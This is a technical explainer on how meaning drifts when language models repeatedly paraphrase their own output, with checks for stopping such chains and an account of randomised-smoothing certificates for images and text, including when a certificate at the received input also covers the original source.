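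A document has more facts to lose than a sentence and more places where the wording can vary, so exact repeats are less likely. A slow loss of facts may not show within 15 rounds. Mixing models preserved the general two-round pattern, increased the number of distinct sentences, and generally sped up the loss of facts in rephrasing. These findings are compatible.

In one sampled chain, again starting from "We begin with a prologue", Llama-3.1-8B had produced a 36-word sentence by round 50. The sentence closely resembled the one from round 49, but it made two claims that were not in the source, that the prologue provided essential background and that it enabled later events to unfold coherently.

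### Settling on a changed meaning

A chain can converge even if it has changed the meaning of its source. The periodicity formula first compares T₃ with T₁, so it never uses the source, T₀. Suppose a model turns "The drug may cause drowsiness" into "The drug causes drowsiness", and then alternates between that sentence and "Drowsiness is a side effect of the drug". The chain scores a perfect 1, although it lost the "may" in the first round.

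A sample chain in Wang and colleagues' paper shows the same thing in practice. The source calls Australia "the best country in the world" and mentions goods made on its shores. The first round changed these to products from around the globe that are available there. By round 5, Australia was "often regarded as one of the best countries" and, in the closing sentence, "truly one of the most remarkable places in the world". Later rounds kept the weaker claim. For a classifier that labels whether a text says Australia is the best country, the correct label has changed.

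*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) reports a more drastic case, in which a 195-word news article passed through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3 Flash, each with an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Of 26 details in the article, an average of 8.8 survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number held steady at about nine. Names and places survived better than percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt. Because the instruction invites omission, the result does not estimate how much a paraphraser loses, but it does show that a chain can be very stable after two thirds of the details are gone.

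Human retelling can also settle on a changed story. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which English participants passed on an unfamiliar tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and gradually made it more conventional. One participant turned the ghosts into a tribe called "Ghosts". Once the story became conventional, it changed little.

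In their own experiment, Breithaupt and colleagues compared chains of three people with chains of three ChatGPT accounts, using 116 short stories and the same instructions. The people read a story and then retold it from memory on the next page. In each human retelling, 55–60% of the concepts were new. ChatGPT condensed the story in the first retelling and changed little afterwards, which matches the drop at the first step in the paraphrase chains. One original was about a lonely old man who bored his neighbours with politics while his wife was away looking after a grandchild. In the third person's version, the wife preferred to be with the grandson because she and her husband fought over politics.

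Ratings of how happy or sad the stories were hardly changed in either kind of chain. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* reports a similar result for surprise, which people passed on accurately even when the facts changed. A sentiment label could therefore remain correct after a chain that makes any fact-based label wrong. These people were retelling from memory, so how often they invented details doesn't show how often people would do so when paraphrasing carefully.

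### Fifteen steps at 98%

Suppose that each round of paraphrasing preserves the meaning with probability 98%, independently of the others. The chance that 15 rounds all preserve it is

0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74

and for 100 rounds it is about 0.13. A paraphraser that looks reliable in a one-step test would then change the meaning in one chain out of four within 15 rounds.

The rounds are not independent, however, and their dependence can raise or lower the chance of preservation. If a chain enters an exact cycle after three rounds, later rounds only repeat earlier changes, so the chance of preservation stays at 0.98³ ≈ 0.94 no matter how long the program runs.

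Some details are also more fragile than others. If a document has 100 facts, of which 90 always survive and ten each have a 20% chance of being lost in any round, then on average 98 remain after the first round. About 90 remain after 15 rounds, because the fragile facts have mostly gone.

An error can also lead to more errors. Once the lorry has become a bus, the paraphraser's next input describes a bus that drops rocks, and the paraphraser may change the rest of the story to fit. Chains that already contain an error may therefore get worse faster than the one-step figure suggests.

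If each of 15 rounds changes the meaning in at most 2% of chains, then at most 15 × 2% = 30% of chains contain a change, and at least 70% keep the meaning throughout, whether or not the changes are independent. But the 2% has to hold for the texts that each round receives, which a test on human sentences does not establish. The bound also covers only changes that the one-step check counts. If the check allows small differences, they can still add up, as they did in the clinic example.

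Chains of edits can lose less content than the simple calculation predicts. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave models a work document, asked for an edit and then for its reversal, and repeated this ten times with various edits. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after one round trip and 71.5% after ten, compared with about 56% if the ten trips were independent at the one-trip rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after one and 80.9% after ten, compared with 72% under the same assumption.

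The score after the first round trip did not reliably predict the score at the end of the chain. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one round trip, 91.5% and 91.1%, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%. These edits were complex, so scores may fall much less with a paraphraser.

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested a task closer to paraphrase, in which models passed a message containing 12 facts through six steps. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, and most of the small loss came at the first step. A small model writing free prose lost 21.8 percentage points between the first step and the sixth. When Zeng inserted a wrong name halfway, it was still there three steps later in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. A good paraphraser will preserve an earlier mistake because nothing in the text it receives reveals the error.

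### Measuring and stopping a chain

A builder who wants to run a paraphraser repeatedly can control drift as follows.

1. **Compare every round with the source.** Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, separates local drift, measured from the previous round, from global drift, measured from the starting text. Local drift helps to find the round where a change happened. Only global drift shows whether the current text can stay in the perturbation set. In the prologue chain, the versions from rounds 49 and 50 were close to each other but far from the source.

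2. **List the facts before starting.** The list should include names, numbers, who did what to whom, negations and expressions of doubt. After each round, check which of them the new text still states. This catches omissions, and a check in the other direction, like FActScore, catches additions. Zeng used 12 fixed questions per message, with answers that a program could compare exactly.

3. **Test entailment both ways.** If the source doesn't entail the new text, the chain has added or changed something. If the new text doesn't entail the source, the chain has lost something. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to Quebec statutes that altered their legal force, such as replacing "must" with "may". Seven measures based on embeddings moved by only 2% to 4% of the distance between an identical sentence and an unrelated one. Two-way entailment moved by 67%. The result may flatter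 entailment models, because their training data contains many similar edits, and Baral did not include harmless rewordings for comparison. The entailment model also gave sentences paired with themselves an average score of only 0.78, so a threshold of 0.99 would reject nearly every unchanged text. A builder should set the threshold after scoring identical pairs and known good paraphrases.

4. **Use embedding similarity as an early warning.** It is cheap and detects large departures, such as a change of subject. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) cautions against calling embeddings blind to negation. In an unmatched comparison, restating a sentence moved the embedding more than reversing its meaning in all 180 cases. In a controlled design, reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Paraphrase chains are closer to the unmatched comparison, because harmless rewording can change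 far more words than deleting "may" does.

5. **Fix the limits in advance.** State the maximum number of rounds, the facts that must survive and the lowest acceptable entailment score in each direction. To choose the number of rounds, run chains from randomly chosen human texts with the same model, prompt and temperature as the final system. People should then compare samples from each round with the source, since an automatic check that misses a lost "may" in round 3 will probably miss it again in round 4.

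6. **Stop at the first failure and go back to the source.** Further rounds would build on the failed text, and the chain is unlikely to repair it. If the aim is to collect 15 rewordings, 15 separate paraphrases of the source are safer than one chain of 15, because a mistake in one of them cannot spread to the others. Drawing them at random from the model's candidates, instead of always taking the likeliest, gives more variety. Each one still needs the same checks.

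## Working out which inputs a certificate covers

A builder who keeps the source can always return to it, but a deployed classifier usually has only the input it receives, which may already be altered. Researchers mostly compute certificates on unaltered test data. Anyone judging these certificates has to check whether they still hold when the system starts from the received input.

### How randomised smoothing produces a certificate

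Many certificates for images and text come from randomised smoothing, which labels an input by majority vote over randomly altered copies of it. Ye and colleagues use this method for synonyms. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the network that labels each copy.

In the standard version for images, each copy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Suppose a share p of the copies, more than half, gets the winning label. Then no change to the picture can alter the result of the vote if its straight-line size is below

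R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If σ = 0.5 and 90% of the copies agree, p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. If 99% agree, the radius is 1.16.

The formula works because changing the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the 10% of copies with other labels all lie on the side the cloud moves towards. After a move of length r, the winning label then keeps a share of at least Φ(1.28 − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches 0.64.

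The program estimates p from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower limit and accepts a small chance of a wrong certificate, such as 0.1%. The sample size therefore caps the radius. If all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 0.9993 and the radius is about 3.2σ. Larger samples raise the cap but take more computing time. *RRISE* (2026) gives the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet pictures, with up to 100,000 copies each, as more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

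### The source, the received input and the inverse set

In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) distinguish distributional from individual guarantees. A distributional guarantee comes from a test set and gives the share of inputs on which a classifier is robust. An individual guarantee concerns the input a system has just received, which someone may already have altered.

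For small pixel changes, a certificate at an input covers both the inputs it could be changed into and the inputs it could have come from, because distance is the same in both directions. Suppose an attacker changes x into x′ by less than R, and the system has a certificate with radius R at x′. The certificate covers everything within R of x′, including x, so the system can conclude that the attack did not change its label. The label may still have been wrong before the attack.

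In general, a certificate at the received input x′ covers S(x′), the altered versions of x′. The source is in that set if the relation is symmetric. If the relation is directional, the source may be outside it, and the system needs a guarantee for the inverse set:

S⁻¹(x′) = {x : x′ is in S(x)}

The set S⁻¹(x′) contains every source that could have produced x′. Showing that an alteration did not change the label requires the classifier to give the same label to x′ and to every member of this set.

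For blur, S(x′) and S⁻¹(x′) barely overlap. If the threat model allows Gaussian blur up to a width of 5, S(x′) contains x′ and blurrier versions of it, while S⁻¹(x′) contains x′ and sharper versions. A picture other than x′ could be in both only if blurring left it unchanged, which happens only when the whole picture is one colour.

The inverse set can also contain sources with different correct labels, such as the striped fabric and plain plastic that a blur turns into the same grey. No classifier, however robust, can then label both correctly.

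The same applies to text, as in the clinic sentences. Suppose a rewording can move a sentence one step along the chain from A to D, and the system receives C.

| Changes the attacker can make | Covered by a one-step certificate at C | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| One step, in either direction | B, C, D | B, C, D |
| One step, forwards only | C, D | B, C |
| Two steps, in either direction | B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

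If rewording runs only forwards, the certificate includes D, which cannot be the source, and omits B, which can.

An attacker who takes two steps can start from A and deliver C. A one-step certificate at A covers B but not C, and one at C does not cover A. Adding a certificate at B would guarantee that A and C share a label, because B would share a label with both. But the system would need a certificate at every sentence the attacker might have passed through. A classifier that labels both A and D correctly for night care cannot have all of these certificates, because its label must change somewhere along the chain, and the sentences on either side of that change cannot have a one-step certificate.

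A larger radius can cover the results of two steps for pixel changes and Gaussian blur, because a builder can calculate the combined size of the steps. For rewordings and most learned generators, even doubling the radius may leave out some two-step results.

### When a certificate at the source holds for the received input

Wong and Kolter apply randomised smoothing to their learned sets by adding the noise to the code z instead of the pixels. Their program draws random codes, generates an image g(z, x) from each one, classifies the images and computes the radius with the usual formula. If a shift d in the code is shorter than the radius, the vote over the images g(z + d, x) has the same winner as the vote over g(z, x).

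Both votes start from the source. A deployed system receives x′ = g(d, x) and has to vote over g(z, x′), which is g(z, g(d, x)). The certificate carries over to this system if

g(z, g(d, x)) = g(z + d, x)

for every code z and every shift d within the radius. In words, altering the picture twice must give the same result as altering it once with the two codes added together. It is also enough if, for each d, the two sides have the same distribution when z is random, because the vote depends only on how often each label occurs. This condition is a derivation from Wong and Kolter's definitions, not a result that they present.

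Ordinary pixel noise meets the condition, since (x + d) + z = x + (d + z). A corruption that loses information generally cannot meet the exact version with Gaussian codes. Gaussian codes can point in any direction, so z can equal −d, and the condition then requires

g(−d, g(d, x)) = g(0, x)

Every alteration must therefore have another that turns its result back into the picture at code zero. If two different sources have the same blurred version, they must also have the same picture at code zero, which is impossible if code zero leaves a picture unchanged.

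Wong and Kolter's prior network also centres the codes differently for a foggy photograph than for the clean one, so running the program on the foggy photograph would certify only further alterations of that photograph. Their certified accuracies are therefore distributional guarantees for a test set whose source photographs are known.

### One-sided noise for blur

Li and colleagues get the missing condition from how their corruptions compose. The variances of successive Gaussian blurs add, so voting around the received picture is the same as voting around the source with a shifted noise distribution. Certification then only requires comparing the original and shifted distributions.

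The noise must be one-sided, because a blur cannot have negative variance. Li and colleagues considered uniform noise, the positive half of a bell curve, and exponential noise, in which small amounts of blur are the most common and larger ones become steadily rarer. If the exponential noise has mean m, and the two most common labels have shares p₁ and p₂, the vote stays the same for any blur with variance

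a < −m · ln(1 − p₁ + p₂)

With m = 10, p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.05, this allows a variance of 23, or a blur 4.8 pixels wide.

Exponential noise suits this problem because its distribution keeps the same shape when the start is cut off. If the received picture has a blur of variance a, the vote loses the copies whose total blur would have been below a. If the noise has mean m, these are a fraction 1 − e^(−a/m) of the original copies, and the rest keep their relative frequencies. When a and m are both 10, the vote loses 63% of the copies. If all of them had the winning label, that label would still have 32% of the original copies against 5% for the runner-up. Li and colleagues compared the three kinds of noise at equal variance on three datasets, and exponential noise gave the largest average certified radius on each.

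This calculation starts from shares measured at the source. The same composition rule also gives a limit for a system that has only the received picture. The votes at the source consist of the copies the system can make, scaled down by e^(−a/m), and sharper copies that it cannot make. In the worst case, all the sharper copies have the runner-up's label. The source still has the same label as the received picture if

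a < m · ln(1 + p₁ − p₂)

With the same shares, the limit is a variance of 6.4, or a width of 2.5 pixels. An individual guarantee can therefore cover part of the inverse set even though the source is not in S(x′), but only up to about half the width that the certificate at the source covers. Even a unanimous vote limits the variance to 0.69m, so covering all blurs up to a width of 5 would need noise with a mean above 36.

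More noise makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 51.6% of pictures against blurs up to 6 pixels wide using noise with a mean of 10, and none with a mean of 5. Raising the mean from 10 to 20 lowered the certified share to 48.4% and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 59.2% to 53.2%.

### Transformations that almost compose

Because of interpolation, rotating an image twice does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the combined angle. Fischer and colleagues handle this by calculating the inverse set, which contains the possible source images. Their program uses the received image and the range of allowed angles to work out the lowest and highest value each source pixel could have had. It then calculates an upper bound on the difference between rotating twice and rotating once, over all these possible sources. Adding ordinary pixel noise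 makes the classifier robust to a difference of that size.

This gives an individual guarantee without the source, but the calculation is slow and the limits can be loose. A faster version estimates the difference from training pictures, so its guarantee holds only with a certain probability for a new picture. Fischer and colleagues report certifying 50% of inputs on a simplified ImageNet against rotations of up to 30 degrees. On the full dataset, Li and colleagues found that the faster version certified 16% of pictures, and only against randomly chosen angles rather than the worst one.

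Hao and colleagues adapt the idea to learned corruptions. They add a second kind of noise inside the network that imitates the corruption, to absorb the part that does not compose. If σ₁ is the noise on the corruption's setting, σ₂ the extra noise and k the largest mismatch between two passes and one, the radius is

R = (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) / (2√(1/σ₁² + k²/σ₂²))

When k is zero, this is the ordinary radius. With σ₁ = σ₂ = 0.5, a mismatch of 1 reduces the radius by 29%, and a mismatch of 2 by 55%. The radius shrinks further if the network imitates the real corruption imperfectly. This approach is practical for a builder whose generator nearly meets the composition condition, because the builder can calculate the mismatch.

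### Certified accuracy for images

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate up to a stated limit.

| Work | Data | Alterations covered | Certified accuracy | Vote starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | Learned corruptions, radius 2.7 | 86.7% | Source |
| | CIFAR-10 | Learned corruptions, radius 3.9 | 39.4% | Source |
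| | CIFAR-10 | Learned corruptions, radius 10.2 | 0% | Source |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | Gaussian blur up to 4 pixels wide | 63.6% | Received input |
| | ImageNet | Gaussian blur up to 6 pixels wide | 51.6% | Received input |
| | ImageNet | Blur, shift, brightness and contrast together | 32.8% | Received input |
| Hao and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | Pixelation | 45.3% | Received input |
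| | CIFAR-10 | Defocus blur | 25.0% | Received input |

The sets differ in size and content, so the rows are not a ranking. Wong and Kolter's three radii contain a quarter, a half and three quarters of the codes of real corrupted pictures. Li and colleagues' blur result on CIFAR-10 is nearly exact, since their strongest attacks reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 65.8%. Random blurs reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 3.4%.

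Wong and Kolter's figure of 86.7% looks doubtful and may be a misprint. It equals the classifier's accuracy on unaltered photographs, so for it to be right, every correctly labelled photograph would need a winning share above 80%. Yet fewer than half of these reached the 89% needed for a radius of 3.9.

Their random codes may also explain why they certified nothing at 10.2. With about 500 numbers in a code and a noise level of 3.19, a typical code is about 71 long, while the radius of the set is 28. Most of the pictures in the vote are therefore outside the perturbation set. Wong and Kolter offer a similar explanation, although they put the length at 23.

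### What remains for paraphrases

The random codes of a language model that rewords text can't be added in this way. Each code is in effect a seed for the model's choice of words, and the sum of two seeds has no particular meaning. For a paraphraser, that leaves the version of the condition that compares distributions, which is the distributional closure that Xin and colleagues describe.

Current paraphrasers do not meet this condition exactly, because models produce two-round cycles when they reword their own output, and a closed paraphraser would not.

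An approximate version still supports a guarantee. If the distributions of rewordings from x and x′ are within a total variation distance of t, no label's share of the vote differs by more than t, so the winner is the same if its lead is more than 2t. With t = 0.05, a lead of more than 10 percentage points is enough. The invented generator that reworded "commenced" and "started" had a distance of 0.49, so it would need a lead of more than 98 points. The bound t must also hold for every sentence in the inverse set, and a test on sampled sentences shows only what is typical.

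Other certificates for text avoid free paraphrase and cover a more restricted set of changes:

- **Swaps from a symmetric table.** Ye and colleagues (2020) use a symmetric synonym table, so a certificate at the received text covers the source if the attacker used the same table and changed each word only once. With a nearest-neighbour list, which need not be symmetric, it may omit the source. An ordinary BERT classifier fell from 91% to 20.1% on film reviews under a word-swapping attack, against a certified 87.35% for their version.

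- **A limited number of edits.** *AdaptDel* (2025) smooths a text by deleting parts of it at random and certifies against a limited number of edits. If the threat model allows both insertions and deletions, the source is within the same number of edits of the received text. If it allows only insertions, the relation is directional and the possible sources are all shorter.

- **A limited number of changed words.** CluCERT, by Wang and colleagues (2025), makes its random copies around the text it receives. Counting changed words is symmetric, so the certificate reaches a source that differs in few enough words. But the system trims each text before voting, so the trimming must also keep the same positions in both texts.

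- **A declared list of edits.** *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) covers a query and a finite list of its rewordings. The required gap in embedding distance between these and edits that change the meaning existed for only 20–30% of short adversarial queries but for 98–100% of long paragraphs. The certificate reaches the source only if the source is on the list made from the received query, and it assumes that the listed edits really do preserve the meaning.

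None of these four covers everything a language model might return when asked to paraphrase a sentence, and none protects against an unlimited chain.

A builder can sometimes avoid the inverse set by fixing the covered regions in advance. *NLP Verification* (2024) verifies a classifier on boxes in embedding space around known sentences, then generates new rewordings to measure how well the boxes contain them. When a text arrives, the system can check whether its embedding falls in a verified box without knowing which sentence the sender started from. If it does, the classifier gives the text the same label as every other text in that box. But a text with a different meaning can also fall in the box, so the builder still has to test the box with deleted hedges, changed numbers and negations.
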